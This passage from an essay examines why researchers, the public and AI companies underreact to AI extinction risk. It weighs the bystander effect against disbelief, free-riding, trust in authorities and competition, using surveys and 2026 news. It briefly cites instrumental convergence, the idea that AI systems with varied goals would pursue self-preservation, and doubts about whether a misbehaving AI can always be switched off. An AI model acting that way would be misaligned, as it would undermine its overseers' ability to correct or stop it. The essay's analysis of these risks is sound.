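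Bensinger saw nothing like this level of concern in what researchers said publicly. He suggested that no researcher wanted to be the first to express alarm, so they all looked vaguely calm and waited for somebody else to do it. This was part of one of his four explanations. He also thought that researchers favoured predictions that sounded cautious, expected AGI to resemble existing systems, and thought about extinction in abstract terms.

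Pluralistic ignorance would produce a gap between private answers and public behaviour, so the 2022 survey is better evidence than anything in the 2008 chapter. The 2021 survey is less relevant, because people who work on the long-term effects of AI are hardly bystanders. But neither figure shows what researchers thought their colleagues believed. To find pluralistic ignorance, a survey would also have to measure this and show that researchers underestimated each other's worry. One reader also doubted that the percentages reflected settled beliefs.

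Bensinger hoped that the field was beginning to take AGI seriously, and thought that one person speaking out might sometimes be enough to get others to voice their worries. Both ideas fit better with a reply that Grace had published in September 2021 than with Yudkowsky's argument.

### What real fire alarms do

Grace had helped run the survey of AI researchers that Yudkowsky cited in his 2017 essay. She agreed with about half of the essay and took no position on whether there would be a fire alarm for AGI. She objected that alarms of the kind he described hardly exist, even for fires, and that people usually escape danger without them.

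Grace gave the name "fear shame hypothesis" to the claim that people show less caution in public because they expect to be judged for being afraid. She accepted it provisionally and started with Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also goes off. The person who is alone jumps up to investigate, while those with actors stay in the room as it rings. In a second film, people who hear a fire alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do, then respond very quickly to a warden in a vest. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to the evacuation expert Ed Galea, diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for.

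The films are closer to anecdotes than data. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the first one, told Grace that it showed a genuine experiment but his team had not written it up. Still, the films are enough to cast doubt on the idea that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, because people who know that others sometimes ignore alarms can't be sure that everyone else thinks it is fine to leave.

Grace guessed that alarms help mostly by alerting people who have not noticed a fire, often because they are asleep. For people who can already smell smoke, she suggested several other ways in which an alarm might get them moving:

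- It is evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgement. A woman who smells smoke and goes to look for a fire may seem to be imagining things, but if an alarm is ringing she has something to point to.
- It carries authority. Students leave a dormitory because they will have a row with the university police if they stay, and so their leaving says nothing about whether they are scared.
- Leaving may simply be the norm, or something a person has already promised to do.
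- The noise is unbearable.

Most of these can work gradually, and none needs a single moment when everyone becomes free to act. Some already existed for AI in 2021. For example, someone nervous about raising the subject could cite the survey Grace had worked on, in which the median machine learning expert gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### How concern spreads

In Grace's experience, people who notice something like smoke talk about it rather than sit in silence until it kills them. One casually asks whether anybody else can smell something. Another sniffs, says yes, and asks whether it is smoke. A third gets up to look. They use each remark to test how the others will react, and the group gradually becomes more or less worried.

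Grace described standing in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang nearby. They remarked on it, joked about it, and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and secretly looked it up on her phone. Under Yudkowsky's theory, the group was hiding its fear. Grace thought that people were also joking to find out how worried the others were, and that the more worried members relaxed when nobody took the jokes further.

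She also gave larger-scale examples of caution that had built up without any alarm. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But smaller groups must already have been worried for the academy to look into it. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began with a few scientists who were uneasy about some experiments. It grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks, although other scientists kept objecting until the end.

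A LessWrong reader replied that the lack of alarms is the problem, and pointed to Covid-19, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and global warming. Neither list shows how often gradual concern is enough, because Grace and the reader each chose cases to make a point. The lists are also compatible, since concern can grow steadily and still arrive too late. Grace said in a footnote that she suspected this would happen with AI. She was therefore closer to Yudkowsky on whether concern would come in time than her criticism of his theory suggests, though unlike him she thought people could make it grow faster.

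She also noticed that plenty of people voice their fears openly. Once a few people have spoken up, they can form a group whose approval matters more to them than outsiders' laughter. Newcomers can then join by conforming to the group. The smoke-filled room may therefore be a good model of how hard it is to raise the first alarm about AI, but a poor model of what happens after a movement has formed.

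### Is it a bias, and is it about fear?

The fact that groups react less than individuals does not show that the groups are wrong. Grace suggested that three people who are each unsure about some smoke may have better grounds for ignoring it than one person alone, who ought to investigate. She saw nothing irrational in sitting still beside two calm actors, since people normally share information and partly defer to each other. There was no fire in the smoke experiment, so perhaps solitary people are the ones who err, by checking too many things, and company restrains them.

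Another detail of that experiment counts against the more flattering view that groups have the advantage of pooling evidence. Students who were alone typically noticed the smoke in under five seconds, but in groups the first person to notice took about 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people in company avoided looking around so as not to seem to stare. If so, being together made the students worse at gathering evidence.

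Grace's most original objection is that the discomfort may have little to do with fear. She listed things she would find hard to do in front of other people, such as wearing a cape, being the first to dance, or correcting a professor's equation. She would even find it hard to leave a room full of people filling out questionnaires if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. All of these would make her conspicuous, but none would make her look scared. She borrowed a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone held back in this way by other people's attention.

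People may hesitate to leave because walking out alone looks like an attempt to lead, and if nobody follows, everyone can see that it failed. This explanation and the fear shame hypothesis make opposite predictions about a person who says, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." The speaker admits to being afraid, which should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear. But the speaker also lets the others know they need not follow, which should make leaving easier if the problem is seeming to lead. Grace's intuition was that the remark would make leaving easier. An experiment on this would test Yudkowsky's diagnosis more directly than the original smoke study did.

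The answer matters for AI because shame about fear would always push people towards too little caution, whereas a dislike of standing out would favour whatever view is most common in the group. It would silence a worried researcher in a relaxed laboratory, but also a relaxed researcher among worried colleagues, much as the commenter in 2010 suspected of LessWrong. Grace still thought the pressure against showing fear was somewhat stronger overall than the pressure to show it. She told readers to take seriously the likelihood that they and everyone else were biased towards "incaution or inaction".

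### Making it easier to act

Grace wanted people to correct for this bias in their own judgement, for example by asking whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI to their current friends. She did not want them to rush into AI safety work merely because no alarm was ever going to sound. Much of her other advice was about making it less awkward to speak up. People who are worried can say so, which makes it easier for the next person, and people who are not can respond with curiosity instead of laughter. Discussions in pairs or small groups should bring out more honest opinions than a full auditorium.

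She also recommended making decisions in advance and at a distance. The official who writes a university's fire policy does not have to look frightened each time the alarm rings. Similarly, an AI company could give someone the authority to halt a project on safety grounds, under rules it had agreed on before anyone was under pressure.

Finally, Grace suggested that people who think a fire alarm is important could build one by choosing measurable benchmarks for AI early on and getting authorities to agree on what precautions to take when a system reaches them. Yudkowsky had been pessimistic about such schemes in 2017. He said that nobody had described a convincing alarm and shown how much time it would leave, and that if one person did, the next would propose something completely different. But an alarm backed by authority can work even when people disagree about the danger, as when students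 file out of a dormitory during a fire alarm while complaining that someone has burned the toast.

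## Other explanations of neglect and the evidence for each

Yudkowsky and Grace disagreed about why the presence of others holds people back, but both thought that it does. Neglect may also have causes that don't depend on people watching one another. People may not believe in the danger, or may believe in it and prefer that someone else pay to prevent it. They may trust the government to handle it. Or they may be openly alarmed but unable to act because of competition. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the useful evidence is whatever would differ if bystander apathy were the cause.

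### People do not believe it

Bensinger came close to this explanation in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, the 2023 post in which he blamed the bystander effect. He wrote that few machine learning researchers had definite reasons for expecting AI to go well. More often, they were moderately worried or their view was "I haven't thought about it much".

A commenter on the post, Violet Hour, thought that Bensinger had misread the survey figures. In Violet Hour's view, many researchers have a "conservative epistemology": they doubt that abstract arguments can establish anything dramatic without more direct evidence. These researchers do not seriously consider extinction as an outcome, so they are not keeping quiet about a risk they have weighed up. They will give a probability when surveyed, but it may not reflect a real belief. Violet Hour added that only about 17% of the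 researchers invited to the 2022 survey had replied, and that worried researchers may have been keener to do so.

If this explanation is right, researchers should be about as unconcerned in private as they are in public, and evidence should change their minds more than learning that their colleagues are worried. The first prediction is a weaker test than it looks, because bystander apathy can also cause private disbelief. The students in the smoke-filled room sincerely believed that there was no fire, partly because of the people sitting next to them.

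Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the reasons for the disbelief. He e-mailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Each then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about technological dangers, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI.

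Among the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth must have thought this while also thinking the risks are overstated.

The experts also knew little of the literature. A basic part of the case for worrying is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among experts who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

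Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His data are consistent with this but do not show it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Safety researchers, who know the terms and are far more worried than anyone else, could alone have produced much of this correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The only test of cause and effect was to give participants randomly assigned passages to read, and the passages made no clear difference. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each passage, and nobody spent more than a few minutes reading, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

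Longer exposure to the arguments may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk among 89 people at a Harvard lecture event rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The attendees had chosen to come and were already very worried. They also heard the arguments alongside other people who took the danger seriously, so either the arguments or the other people's concern could have raised their estimates.

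Plain disbelief looks common among the general public. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that most Americans in an online study disagreed with the most pessimistic claims about AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse*, notes that people more familiar with technology tended to view its large-scale effects more favourably. Field found the opposite pattern for familiarity with safety research, so it evidently matters what people are familiar with.

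### People leave the cost to others

People can also fully understand a danger and still hope that somebody else will deal with it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this as the game mentioned earlier and connected it to diffusion of responsibility. Suppose that *n* players decide at the same time whether to act. Each player gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

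In the symmetric equilibrium, every player holds back with the same probability, *q*. A player who acts is sure of getting *b* − *c*. A player who holds back gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 players all hold back too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. Players will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good, so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ must equal *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* players hold back is then *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If acting costs a quarter of what each player stands to gain, the results are:

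| Players | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 24.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody helps rises towards 25%, even though nobody has misread the danger or anyone else's face. Yudkowsky was right that a group in which nobody ever helps would not stay that way, but this equilibrium is stable despite these failures. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* finds that the problem persists even when group members are closely related, as they were in Yudkowsky's evolutionary story.

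Real bystanders do not follow the model closely. In the experiments where bystanders could not communicate, the victim's estimated chance of getting help did not fall as the group grew.

The model also explains neglect poorly when the stakes are very large. If the burden of acting is a millionth of what each player stands to gain, even an enormous group will fail to act only about once in a million times. Extinction would kill everyone, so under the model somebody would almost certainly make a phone call if that alone could prevent it.

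Yudkowsky's objection works only where one person's help is enough, and reducing existential risks takes many contributors. Suppose that a project needs a thousand people and nobody has joined. The first person to join would put in effort and achieve nothing, so the group can settle into complete inaction. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Let George Do It*, that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing what its members all want.

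How far knowing free-riding explains neglect depends on whom people care about. If a $10,000 donation lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, a donor who valued their own life at $10 million would get one cent's worth of safety from it. If the donor cared equally about eight billion other people, the donation would be worth $80 million to them. Knowing free-riding therefore explains well why selfish people do nothing, but it is a poor explanation of inaction by people who give generously to strangers and believe that the risk is real.

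People who knowingly free-ride should respond differently from people who hide their worry. Free-riders would admit in private that the danger is serious, and learning that others are worried too would not lead them to act. If one volunteer were enough, learning this might even make them less likely to act, because somebody else would probably do it. They would prefer a tax to pay for prevention, since everyone would have to contribute. The evidence that people neglect existential risks for this reason is mostly a game-theoretic argument that they could.

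### People trust the authorities to cope

A LessWrong post, *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, proposed that people avoid learning about existential risks because the subject is so large and confusing. It drew on *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), in which the psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay argued that ignorance can sustain itself. In their account, people who do not understand a problem feel dependent on the government to manage it. Doubting something they depend on is uncomfortable, so they trust the government more and then avoid information that might undermine that trust.

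In the first experiment, 48 students read about two obscure ways of generating energy, in either simple language or heavy jargon. Those who read the jargon understood less but trusted the Canadian authorities more to manage the technology (6.3 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale). A second experiment with 46 students had the same result for a type of biofuel. Students who read the jargon were also more likely to choose pictures of dependence to represent the public's relationship with the government, and this partly accounted for their greater trust.

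In the third study, Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how complicated they found managing energy resources, then told some that the United States had 240 years of oil left and others that it had only 40. Among people told 40 years, those who found the subject more complicated were more eager to avoid learning how bad the situation was, but there was no significant link among people told 240 years.

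Shepherd and Kay mention the bystander effect as another case of people handing responsibility to others, but they predict a different response to urgency. Bystanders hesitate less when an emergency is clearly dangerous, whereas Shepherd and Kay expect confused people to look away more as a problem becomes more pressing. If they are right, more urgent warnings about extinction could make some people look away. The post's advice was to begin with risks that are easy to understand, such as large asteroids.

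The evidence is suggestive but fragile, because the first two experiments had small samples and the main result in each of the three studies only just reached statistical significance. One reader of the post objected that subjects such as global warming and peak oil were so political that people might have been taking sides. That is a fair objection to the oil study, which relied on people's own sense of how complex the issue was, but it does not explain why randomly assigned jargon made students more trusting. Another reader saw no bias, arguing that most people are busy and can do almost nothing about an existential risk, so it is sensible for them to leave it to specialists. This is the free-rider's reasoning again, with the added assumption that some competent specialist is already working on the problem.

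Americans do not seem to have much trust in government to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job. The Associated Press's own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. The poll does not rule out the explanation, because people can distrust politicians and still assume that engineers or officials somewhere are dealing with the problem. But it makes trust in government an unlikely main reason for American inaction on AI in 2026.

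### People are alarmed, but competition stops them

The same poll found that 64% of adults, including majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though many of them may have been thinking of something other than extinction. Almost as many wanted the government to protect workers, and a truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. Because of concerns like these, most Americans can reject the idea of an AI apocalypse and still want AI to slow down.

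People who build the most advanced systems make a better test, because they have almost certainly heard the arguments. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new models. Researchers told her they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

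Some of the executives also sound alarmed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how quickly they make AI more capable. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". He said he had not simply stopped because careful companies that do not build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these principles as including compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI development.

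In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's sacrifice solves the problem, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and leaves the danger almost as great, because they carry on. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none gains by going first. Governments can face the same problem. Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

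If hidden worry were the obstacle, AI companies should begin to act once people at several of them had spoken up, whereas competition would lead them to continue development and ask for rules that bind everyone. The competition explanation fits the events of 2026 better, though not perfectly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have taken some steps on their own. Spokespeople told Mills that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security, and that OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

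Executives' statements about this call for some caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race for market share and investment is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company may benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. Executives who do not want to stop can also use "our competitors would not stop" as an excuse. The employees' fears are harder to dismiss as marketing, since they reflect badly on their employers.

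### What open alarm means for a theory of hidden alarm

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since then, anyone could easily have found out that serious people were worried. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, in which Bensinger summarizes Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, had predicted that worrying loudly about AGI would probably remain socially risky "even on the eve of AGI's invention". That now looks too pessimistic, since the head of a leading AI company is calling for a slowdown and most adults agree that AI is moving too fast.

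The leading AI companies have kept racing to build more powerful models even though people have spoken up about the risk. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. Concealed worry therefore cannot be the main reason the companies continue. It may still have been important in 2008 or 2017, when far fewer respected people had spoken up, and the theory explains part of the neglect if their silence delayed the public debate by years.

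Some people also still conceal their concern. A researcher who sees a famous scientist's signature does not know what colleagues at the next desk think, and subjects in the smoke experiment were influenced by the people in the room with them. Mills's sources spoke anonymously. But employees who stay anonymous may fear being fired rather than looking foolish, and that fear would need a different remedy, such as legal protection for whistleblowers.

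### Do people underestimate each other's worry?

If there were pluralistic ignorance about AI risk, people would underestimate how worried others are, which none of the four rival explanations requires.

Mildenberger and Tingley looked for this kind of mistake in beliefs about climate change. Their paper, *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, used six surveys of the public and of political and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All these groups underestimated how many people held pro-climate views, and they tended to assume that others thought as they did. In an experiment, support for climate policies rose after people learned what others really believed. So people can misjudge each other's views about a large, slow danger, and correcting the mistake can make some difference.

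No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people's worry about AI risks with their guesses about how worried others are. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) comes closest, combining an online survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments of about 250 people each. It found that people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and that this made them less willing to use it. This counts somewhat against the assumption that the public is secretly more frightened than it looks. It does not directly contradict it, because a person can enjoy using a chatbot and also worry about extinction, and people might underestimate both in others.

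AI researchers would be the most informative group to ask. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A follow-up study could have researchers guess that percentage, tell a random half the true figure, and test whether that half became more willing than the rest to raise the subject at work. If most guesses were about right, researchers' silence could not be due to underestimating their colleagues' concern.
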